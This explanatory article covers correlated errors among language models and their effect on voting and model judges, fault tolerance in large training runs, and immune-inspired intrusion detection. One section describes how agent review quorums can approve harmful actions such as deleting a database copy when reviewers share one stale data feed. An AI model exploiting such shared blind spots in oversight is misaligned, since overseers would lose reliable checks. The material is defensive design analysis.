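When two models get the same question wrong but give different answers, their errors don't reinforce each other in a vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42% compared with 13%. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. If the answer key is mistaken, good models that give the correct answer will also appear to share an error.

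Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This limits how well one model can check another, since a model acting as judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two results may be compatible, because the first study measured identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while the second measured failures on the same test inputs. It's unclear whether future models will be more or less diverse.

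How much correlation reduces the value of a group can be put as a single number. Suppose each of N agents is wrong with probability h, so that its error (1 if wrong, 0 if right) has variance v = h(1 − h). Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The variance of the group's average error includes N terms of size v, one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair:

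variance = (Nv + N(N − 1)rv)/N² = (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

A group of M independent agents would have variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents to which the group is equivalent:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0, the effective number of agents is N. Otherwise it cannot exceed 1/r, however many agents join. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this correction for correlated voters to work from 1989 and 1992.

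*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r for language models that trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast. The main experiment used copies of one small Meta model and questions designed around common misconceptions. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. At this correlation, adding more agents can't raise that number above 1/0.70, or 1.43, and markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were all about equally accurate. The ten-agent market was right 68% of the time and a single agent 70%, a difference within the margin of error.

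They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion weights, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it also made the agents less diverse, raising the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, at which ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones.

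Other studies give similar figures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that each settled about 82% of questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, a vote would have reached 91%, but the errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, so voting improved accuracy by about one percentage point.

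### Slips and misconceptions

Voting worked almost perfectly in one of these studies and barely at all in others, mainly because it filters out random slips but not shared misconceptions. A slip, such as miscopying a digit, is unlikely to recur in the same form. But a misconception, such as using the wrong circle, produces the same wrong answer each time, and each repetition adds a vote for that answer.

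Single-answer accuracy doesn't reveal which kind of error is at work. Consider three imaginary models, each of which is right 69% of the time when asked once:

| How the model errs | One answer | Vote among many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right 69% of the time on every question | 69% | nearly 100% |
| Right 90% of the time on seven questions in ten; on the rest, right 20% of the time and otherwise always wrong in the same way | 69% | 70% |
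| As in the row above, but with the wrong answers to hard questions spread evenly over ten alternatives | 69% | nearly 100% |

With enough repeated answers, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Voting can therefore succeed on open-ended problems even if most individual answers are wrong. In the third row, the model gets hard questions right only 20% of the time, but each wrong answer appears only 8% of the time. The effective number does not capture this effect because its formula depends only on whether each answer is wrong, not on which wrong answer it is. The errors in the second and third rows therefore have the same correlation, about 0.48.

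The Hanoi puzzle resembles the first row because nearly every step was easy and the errors were mostly slips. Questions about common misconceptions are close to the second row by design, so the figure of 1.4 probably understates the value of ten agents on ordinary questions.

The accuracy of a mixed group's vote also depends on how accurate its members are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The researchers conclude that no unsupervised method of combining the answers would recover this knowledge, but they report testing only simple majority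 voting.

The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average, so whether it succeeded depends on the baseline. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out that most studies of voting compare repeated answers from one model with a single answer from the same model, and so do not test whether a mixed group beats its best member. A user who knows which model is best for a task is usually better off using it; otherwise, the vote is safer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that models cannot be fully independent, but reports that the error correlations in committees of different models were low enough for voting to be effective in its experiments.

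### Quorums of agents

In some systems, agents can delete a database copy or change a security policy only if a quorum (a required number of reviewing agents) approves. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that reviewers often rely on the same data. Suppose three of five reviewers must approve a change, and three of them read the same out-of-date monitoring feed. The feed is a single fault that causes an error in all three reviewers, and the resulting failure is that a harmful change passes review. Using three different models would not help, because they would all read the same feed.

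He and Yu measure a quorum's resilience by the smallest number of upstream faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. In this example, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals doesn't help, because the original three can still approve the change by themselves. The designer has to change the approval rule or give the reviewers separate evidence. For example, to find out whether a database copy is still in use, one reviewer might check network traffic, another the signals that running services send out, and a third the transaction log. The paper supports this with proofs and simulations, and provides 120 tasks that others can use to test real models.

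In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu compare such quorums with Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that let computers reach agreement even if some of them lie or behave arbitrarily. These methods assume that only a limited number of participants misbehave and that the others check each proposal correctly. But an agent can vote on time, sign its vote and follow every other rule, and still approve a change it should have rejected. If several agents do this for the same reason, the quorum can approve a wrong action while working as designed. The paper recommends measuring how many agents approve the same bad proposal in the worst cases, instead of assuming that different suppliers or prompts make them independent.

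### What real diversity would require

Repeated calls to one model provide redundancy, while a committee of different models looks more like degeneracy. But degeneracy protects a system only if the different structures fail under different conditions. Ron and colleagues studied programs that differed in language, model and coding agent. They examined 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had each failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

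The evidence on easy ways to make models differ is mixed. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, but prompt style barely affected how much failures overlapped among Nogueira and colleagues' programs. In Begin and colleagues' market, giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Making the model's choices more random also reduced it, but accuracy fell at high settings. Choosing models by their measured overlap seems more promising, since some pairs in Nogueira and colleagues' study shared far fewer failures than others. Each model also has to be good enough on its own, or a diverse group will outvote its best member.

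Combining a language model with a different kind of system gives a larger difference in structure. A short program that checks the rules of Towers of Hanoi would have rejected the illegal move at step 10,241 however many votes it received. The program can't write an essay or explain the puzzle, so its abilities only partly overlap with the model's. It has its own faults, but it is unlikely to misread a list the way the model did.

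This only works for tasks where someone can write down what counts as correct. No program can settle most questions of Colombian law. Manrique and colleagues instead suggest basing answers on authoritative legal sources. That would address gaps in the models' knowledge, but a committee that consults a single database would be exposed to any outdated statute in it.

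## Keeping large training runs going when hardware fails

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, and some of the chips break along the way. Developers usually stop the run, replace the broken machine and resume from a saved copy. They took this method from older large-scale computing, and it draws little on biology.

A large training run uses many graphics processing units (GPUs) at once. In each training step, every GPU processes its share of the text and helps compute a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The GPUs then combine their gradients, update the weights and start the next step together. Because each step needs all of them, one broken GPU can halt the whole run.

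Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant manual help only three times.

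The individual chips were fairly reliable. A group of N machines with the same failure rate fails N times as often as one machine (*Optimal Checkpointing Period*, 2013), so an average of 3.1 hours between interruptions across the whole run works out to one interruption per 5.8 years of running for each GPU.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system from the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), again from Meta, reports on a recurring training job and on what happens at three times its size.

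| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected in 54 days | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 70-billion-weight model | 9,600 | 155 failures and 20 deliberate restarts in three months | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 44% if everything restarts |

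The companies measured these figures on their own clusters, so the figures don't show which method is best. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) points out that no published study had compared such methods on the same cluster with the same faults.

### From alarm to restart

ByteRobust illustrates the usual sequence of detection, isolation, replacement and restart.

Without special monitoring, a hung GPU goes unnoticed until the other GPUs time out waiting for it, after about ten minutes. ByteRobust detects a hung GPU driver within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. It also raises an alarm if the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) jumps fivefold or a result is not a valid number.

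If the alarm clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust removes it immediately. Otherwise it stops the run and tests the hardware. If every machine passes, it restarts the run in case the fault was temporary. If the run fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training program, which engineers keep modifying throughout a run. In 19 large jobs, immediate removal resolved 33% of failures, restarting 23%, and undoing changes 9%.

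The last resort, which only 1.2% of failures required, is to rerun a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. ByteRobust first tests six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group 12–15 gives wrong results. It then regroups the machines so that each group contains every sixth one, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. This method works if only one machine is faulty and its fault recurs during the test.

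If a run hangs without an error message, ByteRobust compares what the program was doing on each machine. Most healthy machines will be at the same point, so it flags those that differ, in effect taking a majority vote. It then removes the whole group containing the flagged machines, typically eight machines in all, although only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the removal of six or seven healthy machines because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

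The replacements are spare machines that have already loaded the software and passed their own tests. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, assuming that machines fail independently, which means four for a job with 1,024 machines. A broken network switch can take out 32 machines at once. After a common-mode failure like this, the run has to wait while the system prepares more spares.

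Finally, the machines load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole state of the run, including the weights and the position in the training data. The run loses only the work done since that checkpoint was saved. ByteRobust keeps checkpoints in the machines' own memory and backs each one up on a machine in a different group, so that removing a whole group does not destroy both copies.

### How often to save

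Saving often takes time away from training, but saving rarely means more work to redo after a failure. Let C be the time one checkpoint takes, T the interval between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, whatever the distribution of failure times, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes. Each failure therefore costs T/2 of work, and the share lost in this way is T/(2M). Together they come to

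wasted share = C/T + T/(2M)

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is smallest where its slope, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

T = √(2CM)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to a 1974 paper by Young. With a failure every 3.1 hours (186 minutes) and a checkpoint that takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then each take 5.2% of the time. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total waste only from 10.4% to 13%. Restarts add to this waste, but they hardly affect the best interval as long as they are short compared with the time between failures.

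If failures came every 18 minutes, the best interval for the same one-minute checkpoint would be 6 minutes, and a third of the time would still be wasted. Shortening the pause for each checkpoint greatly reduces this waste. ByteRobust copies the data while the GPUs are computing, so a checkpoint holds up training for at most 0.04 seconds in its tests. With a failure every 3.1 hours, the rule would then give an interval of about 30 seconds. ByteRobust saves after every step, which slows training by less than 1%.

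### Carrying on without the damaged part

Low-overhead checkpoints don't shorten restarts. Scaling up Llama 3's failure rate would give one failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. A full restart at that size takes about 10 minutes, partly because all the GPUs have to reconnect to each other. This leaves about 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%.

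One solution divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each training a complete copy of the model on different text. If a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the other 11 continue after a short pause. Once repaired, the group copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the others' combined gradient, which brings it to the same weights as the other groups.

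In a test on 98,000 GPUs, training paused for a total of about 3 minutes when a group of GPUs dropped out and later rejoined. If the repair takes 10 minutes, the cluster trains at 11/12 of its full speed for the other 7. In an 18-minute cycle, that leaves 8 minutes at full speed, so productive time is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. Salpekar and colleagues could do only one short run at full size. They tested the effect on the finished model using 256 GPUs and much smaller models, and found no lasting loss of quality.

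Google uses a similar approach. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its system loses tens of seconds per interruption and then continues at about 97% of full speed while the failed part recovers. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each group some of the other groups' data as well, so that the step still includes a failed group's work. This requires two to three times as much computation, but in simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs it cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary replication.

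### Wrong results without an alarm

The methods described so far work only if the failure is detected. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. The cause may be a manufacturing defect, wear, or a part that malfunctions only when hot. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch the mistake because the number was already wrong when it was stored.

Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). It caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, silent data corruption and related numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5%. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion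 had jumped by more than 10 million.

Copies of the model don't protect a training run from an error until someone detects it. The GPUs combine their gradients at each step, so a wrong value from one of them can enter every copy. The copies still match, and any checkpoint saved afterwards contains the error too. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when detection is very slow, the interval between checkpoints should be at least as long as the detection delay. But *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the square-root rule for setting the interval remains a good approximation whatever the delay. Under either approach, recovery requires a checkpoint from before the error.

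In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how much harm these errors do, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with software that makes healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results. The loss curves were nearly identical, although the weights drifted steadily apart. The corrupted gradients differed from the correct ones by at most 5.1%.

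Drifting weights do not necessarily make a model worse. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine the loss rose sharply near the end of one task, and the resulting model scored 0% instead of 91%.

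*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) simulated permanent defects in NVIDIA's H100 chip and reproduced their effects in 7,664 training runs. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of runs produced a model that predicted text as well as usual. Defects that affected 1% of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on prediction. For the smaller of the two models tested, 17% of runs using an older 16-bit format crashed and 11% produced a worse model. With 8-bit numbers, 42% crashed but only 0.5% produced a worse model. More crashes may be the better outcome, since operators notice a crash and can return to a checkpoint. Some models with normal loss curves also did worse on language tests, so checking the loss alone is not enough.

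Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, studied errors in computing a model's output. Many caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. The most lasting damage came from errors in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, though these barely moved the loss at first. Xia and colleagues therefore run these calculations twice and use less compute-intensive checks elsewhere, which slows training by 1.7–6.8%.

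Repeating a whole training step can also work when a fault is suspected. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults that each set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. When they repeated any step with an unusual change in the weights, the final loss matched that of a fault-free run, and the monitoring slowed training by only about 1%. However, they switched the faults off during the repeat. A chip with a permanent defect could produce the same error both times, and the two results would then agree.

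All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the simulated faults were often much more frequent than real ones. The results also differ on which calculations are most vulnerable. In Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, faults did lasting harm almost only when they occurred while the GPUs were computing gradients, but Tyagi and colleagues found that faults were just as dangerous during the computation of the model's output.

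Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare group of GPUs to repeat the work of a different group at each step, then comparing the two gradients. Google immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares checksums from each chip. But this misses errors in steps that don't look suspicious, and hardware tests miss some errors too. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that the most damaging corruption goes uncounted. If so, the published rates are too low.

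### What an organism cannot do

A training run can stop for ten minutes without harm. Its state consists of numbers that engineers can copy exactly, and one working GPU can replace another. ByteDance's engineers sometimes repeat a few steps after changing the program, to check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. An animal, by contrast, has to keep breathing while it heals, and nobody can restore its brain to an earlier state. A person who loses speech after a stroke has to relearn it with the brain tissue that remains.

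The case for biological repair methods is much weaker in training clusters, because healing and relearning are ways to recover without a saved copy or a spare part, and a data centre has both. A method inspired by them would have to work better than reloading a file. When a cluster is already productive 95–97% of the time, even a perfect method could add only a few percentage points. The same argument applies to a trained model with damaged weights if an intact copy exists.

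There is more to gain from fault tolerance at 100,000 GPUs. The newest designs resemble organisms in that the healthy parts keep working while the damaged part recovers. But the damaged part recovers by copying a healthy one, which an injured brain region cannot do.

Biological models are more useful where stopping, copying or rolling back is impossible. A robot with a broken leg may be far from any spare, an agent can't undo a payment by reloading its weights, and a cloud service can't stop for ten minutes without failing its users. Rollback also can't begin until someone detects the fault. The immune system has to recognise microbes it has never encountered, without an intact copy of the body for comparison, and engineers have tried to imitate that ability in computer security.

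## Artificial immune systems for detecting intruders

The adaptive immune system makes its receptors largely at random, so some of them fit the body's own proteins. T cells, a class of white blood cell, mature in the thymus, an organ that contains most of these proteins. An immature T cell that binds to one of them dies, a process immunologists call negative selection. The surviving cells don't attack the body's own tissue but can react to microbes the body has never encountered.

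Most virus scanners of the early 1990s could detect only viruses whose code the scanners' makers had already studied. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a method, modelled on the thymus, for detecting unfamiliar viruses. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

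### Random detectors

The program splits the data it protects, such as a file, into strings of equal length. It then generates random strings of the same length and deletes any that match a string from the data. The remaining strings become detectors, which the program keeps comparing with the data. The detectors matched nothing when the data were known to be good, so any match means that the data have changed.

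Exact matches between long strings are very rare, so Forrest and colleagues counted two strings as matching if they agreed in at least r adjacent positions. For example, 10110100 and 00110011 agree in the second to fifth positions, so they match if r is 4 or less.

In a small example from the paper, the normal strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The candidate 1000 agrees with 0000 in its last three places, so the program deletes it. The candidate 1101 never agrees with a normal string in two adjacent places, so it becomes a detector. If 0000 later changes to 0100, the new string matches 1101 in the middle two places and sets off an alarm.

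### The cost of finding detectors

Suppose the strings are 32 bits long and r is 8. Two random strings agree in eight given places with probability 1/2⁸. A run of agreement can start at the first place, or at any of the next 24 places if the strings disagree just before it, which has probability 1/2. The probability P that two random strings match is therefore about

P = 2⁻⁸ × (1 + 24 × 1/2) = 13/256, or about 0.05

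A random change escapes n detectors with probability (1 − P)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᴾ, where P is the chance that a single detector catches it. To miss only 10% of changes, the program needs n = (ln 10)/P detectors, which is about 45 here, regardless of how much data they protect.

Finding 45 usable detectors is the expensive part. A random candidate avoids all s normal strings with probability (1 − P)ˢ, so the program has to generate about

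n/(1 − P)ˢ

candidates. With 100 normal strings, one candidate in 183 survives. With 200, only one in about 34,000 does, although 200 such strings amount to just 800 bytes of data.

| Adjacent places that must agree (r) | Normal strings | Detectors needed | Candidates to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 45 | 8,300 |
| 8 | 200 | 45 | 1.5 million |
| 11 | 200 | 410 | 1,260 |

The last row shows that a stricter rule can avoid the explosion in candidates. Forrest and colleagues found that the number of candidates is lowest when P is about 1/s. But each detector then covers less, so the program needs nine times as many detectors and monitoring takes nine times as much computation.

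Real programs were much easier to protect than this calculation suggests, because their contents are far from random. For one DOS program of 655 strings, with r set to 9, the formula predicts that producing ten detectors takes roughly 100 million candidates. The researchers needed only 7,274 candidates on average, and the ten detectors caught an infection by a simple virus in all 100 trials. That virus altered or added about 76 strings, which gave the detectors many chances to find a change. When the researchers changed a single instruction in another program, 50 detectors detected it only 38% of the time.

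A checksum would catch nearly any change to a file with far less computation. Forrest and colleagues thought the advantage of their method was that each computer has its own random detectors, so a virus that gets past one computer may not get past the next. If ten computers each miss 10% of changes independently, the chance that all ten miss the same change is 1 in 10 billion.

### Holes that every computer shares

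Some changes go undetected on every computer, however many there are. In the four-string example, the normal strings begin with 10, 01 or 00, so a detector must begin with 11. By the same reasoning, its middle two digits must be 10 and its last two must be 01 or 10. Only 1101 meets all three conditions. It catches eight of the twelve abnormal strings and misses the other four, including 1000.

In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest define holes as abnormal strings that no detector can match without also matching something normal. If all the computers on a network use the same matching rule on the same data, they have the same holes and all miss the same strings, which is a common-mode failure.

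Their remedy was to have each computer rearrange the digits in its own random order before matching. If one computer swaps the middle two digits of every string, its only possible detector is 1010, which does catch 1000. In their simulations, this improved detection of abnormal connections that resembled normal ones by up to a factor of three. They compare the rearrangement to the molecules that display protein fragments to T cells. These molecules differ from person to person, so one person's immune system may detect a virus that another's misses.

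### Fifty computers and seven intrusions

Hofmeyr and Forrest built these ideas into LISYS, which monitors network traffic. It turns each new connection into a 49-bit string that encodes the two computers and the service they use. In their main test, they simulated 50 computers with 100 detectors each. The system deleted a new detector if it matched any connection during a four-day trial. The remaining detectors lasted two weeks on average before new random ones replaced them, so the system could adapt to gradual changes in traffic.

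They also imitated several ways the body avoids attacking itself. A detector raised an alarm only after about ten matches in quick succession. If a human operator did not confirm the attack within a day, the detector was deleted. Confirmed detectors could become "memory" detectors, which needed only one match to raise the alarm again.

LISYS detected all seven intrusions, mostly probes for weak points, that the researchers had recorded on a university network. It raised 1.76 false alarms a day, or one for every 14,000 connections. At that volume of traffic, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced 250 a day.

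The test was easier than a live network would have been. The researchers removed traffic to web and file servers, which has no stable pattern because new visitors constantly connect. They also simulated normal traffic by sampling at random from 3,900 recorded connections, so the test contained no new but harmless behaviour, a common cause of false alarms.

Their other experiments measured the effects of individual mechanisms. Cutting the trial period from four days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day. The ten-match threshold reduced false alarms almost tenfold, but a patient attacker can stay below it by making few connections. The operator's confirmation reduced false alarms threefold. When the same abnormal connections returned after 20 days, memory detectors helped LISYS catch 75% of them, up from 25% the first time.

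A simplified version of LISYS had mixed results on a six-computer network. Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman report in *Revisiting LISYS* that it detected two of the five attacks in one group. In another test, a stealthy scan of the network followed by a noisy one, it detected nothing unusual in the first half of the traffic.

### IBM's digital immune system

IBM borrowed the overall course of an immune response but not the random receptors. According to Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, IBM's David Chess suggested the idea in 1991, and Symantec began selling the first product to use it in October 2000.

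A computer that found suspicious code sent a sample to a central laboratory. Machines there ran decoy programs to lure the virus into infecting them, then extracted a signature, a piece of the virus's code that scanners could use to recognise it. The laboratory sent the signature and instructions for removing the virus to the infected computer, and then to other customers.

*Beyond Virtual Vaccinations* (Christensen, 1999) reports the developers' claim that IBM's system usually produced a cure in less than five minutes. For the Melissa email virus of March 1999, *Automated Virus Busters* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) gives 40 minutes for IBM's system and six hours for Symantec's human analysts. These figures measure how fast the system could produce a cure, not how many infections it prevented in use. Chess considered the surge of requests during an epidemic a harder problem than the analysis.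 The number of samples could rise a thousandfold, so IBM added gateways that recognised repeat samples and answered them from stored results.

Some unusual viruses still needed a human analyst. In ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), Chess says harmless files were the hardest cases because the system could spend a long time searching for a virus that wasn't there. After a rumour that Windows Explorer was a virus, customers sent in thousands of copies of it. He adds that a false alarm can cost a company more than a real virus.

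Steve White, who also worked on the system, told Christensen that Forrest's group had followed biology more exactly, but that the analogy breaks down because people put new files on their computers every day, whereas all of a person's cells come from that person. He thought the group's approach might suit intrusion detection but would make too many mistakes with viruses.

### Kim and Bentley's test, and Stibor's

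The computation needed to generate detectors became a serious problem with richer network data. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley described each connection with a string of 33 symbols, each with ten possible values. With a loose matching rule, a day of computing produced no valid detectors. With a strict rule, they could generate detectors, but not enough to cover the abnormal strings. Balthrop and colleagues objected that the traffic covered only about 16 minutes, too short to establish what is normal.

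In *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) argued that researchers had copied the immune system too naively and that negative selection was unsuitable for detecting network intrusions. By then, some researchers had replaced the bit strings with points in space to reduce the amount of computation. Each measurement of a connection is one coordinate of a point, and each detector is a sphere that grows around a random centre until it touches normal data.

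Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, tested this version on a standard collection of network records with 41 measurements each. It caught at most 2.66% of attacks, while two standard statistical methods caught more than 99%. One of these methods draws a boundary around the normal data, and the other estimates the density of normal data in each region of the space.

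The immune-inspired program had stopped after making 1.4 detectors on average. The geometry of high-dimensional space probably explains this. In a 41-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, two random points are typically about 2.6 apart, but a random point is about 3.7 from a corner. Most measurements in these records are close to 0 or 1, so the records lie near corners. The first sphere can therefore contain almost every random point without touching a normal record. The program checks its coverage by sampling random points, finds nearly all of them inside the sphere and stops. But the attacks are also near the corners, outside the sphere.

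The comparison has weaknesses. Stibor and colleagues measured false alarms on the same normal records they had used for training, so a method that memorised those records would score perfectly. One such method caught every attack with no false alarms at most settings. Almost 99% of the attacks were of one broad type, attempts to overload a computer. The researchers acknowledged that one dataset could not rule out the method for all high-dimensional data.

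Still, a detection rate below 3% is a failure. The method was attractive mainly because it needed no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect (*Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, 2008). But *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) found that the version with spheres needed attack examples to be accurate, while the statistical method that draws a boundary did not.

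### Doing without random generation

For bit strings, at least, a program can avoid most of this computation. Balthrop and colleagues note that if the normal data are fixed, dynamic programming, which combines solutions to smaller problems, can generate detectors in linear time. Matching depends only on pieces of r adjacent digits, so a program can list the pieces that appear at each position in normal data and build detectors from the others, just as 11, 10 and 01 overlap to make 1101. For 32-bit strings with r = 8, there are 25 positions and 256 possible pieces at each, or 6,400 pieces, however many normal strings there are. That number roughly doubles each time r increases by one, so the method works best for short pieces. In LISYS, where normal traffic kept changing, Balthrop and colleagues found random generation good enough.

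A program with this list no longer needs detectors, because it can raise an alarm whenever a piece appears at a position where it never appears in normal data. In the four-string example, this catches 11 of the 12 abnormal strings, three more than the only possible detector catches. The exception is 1000, because each of its pieces also appears in a normal string. Better algorithms thus resolve the objection that random generation takes too much computation, but they can't remove the holes that come from looking only at short pieces.

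This leaves a record of which short patterns are normal. Forrest's group similarly characterised programs by short sequences of their signals to the operating system, which Christensen also describes. Negative selection is still in use, and *Robust Anomaly Detection for Time-series Data* (2022) uses it mainly to store patterns of normal data.

### Signs of danger

Both the thymus and these programs distinguish self from foreign. That distinction is too simple even for the body, which tolerates foreign material such as food and many harmless microbes. In 1994, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed danger theory, which holds that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage. Under this theory, a foreign protein provokes little reaction in healthy tissue but may provoke a strong one among injured cells.

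Immunologists still debate how the body decides what to attack. In *The natural defense system and the normative self model*, Kourilsky, Margulies and colleagues (2016) suggest that the body's defences respond to any departure from its norms, whether or not the source is foreign. They note that infections and cancers can cause similar disorder. For example, both can make cells die by necrosis, which sends strong signals to the immune system, instead of by the orderly process called apoptosis.

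LISYS already contained a crude version of a danger signal. T cells usually need a second signal, often from damaged tissue, before they attack, and the operator's confirmation served as the second signal in LISYS. Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped to replace that confirmation with automatically detected signs of damage, such as a slowdown in the network.

Dendritic cells collect protein fragments and chemical signals in the body's tissues, then present the fragments to T cells in a way that encourages or discourages an attack. IEEE's *Artificial immune systems* describes the dendritic cell algorithm as a model of how these cells combine signals to separate danger from harmless noise. In a computer, a danger signal might be a burst of failed connections and a safe signal might be steady traffic. Each artificial cell records recent events, such as which programs were running, and adds up the signals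 that arrive at the same time. When it has collected enough, it labels all its events dangerous or safe. A program's final score is the share of cells that labelled it dangerous.

The central calculation is very simple. Suppose each cell adds up the danger signals, D, and subtracts twice the safe signals, S. It gives the label "dangerous" if

D − 2S > 0

On a graph of D against S, the equation D = 2S is a straight line with dangerous cases on one side and safe ones on the other, so this rule is a linear classifier, one of the simplest tools in statistics. Collecting signals over time and pooling many cells smooths out brief fluctuations, but the algorithm still behaves much like a linear classifier. For instance, it can't apply the rule that heavy traffic is dangerous at night and light traffic is dangerous by day if its only signals are traffic level and time of day. A designer would have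 to supply a signal that already combines the two. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing the signals and their weights, and biology gives little guidance on which measurements of a computer correspond to damaged tissue.

### Which borrowings were useful

The most useful idea from the thymus was to reject any detector that reacts to something normal. IBM's system did this by checking candidate signatures against a statistical model of clean code, but it took those candidates from the virus itself, so it did not have to search through random strings. Kim and Bentley likewise concluded that negative selection is better at filtering out bad detectors than at producing good ones. Random generation suits a body that makes enormous numbers of cells in parallel and has no list of the microbes it will meet, but it is much less useful on a computer that can list the normal patterns.

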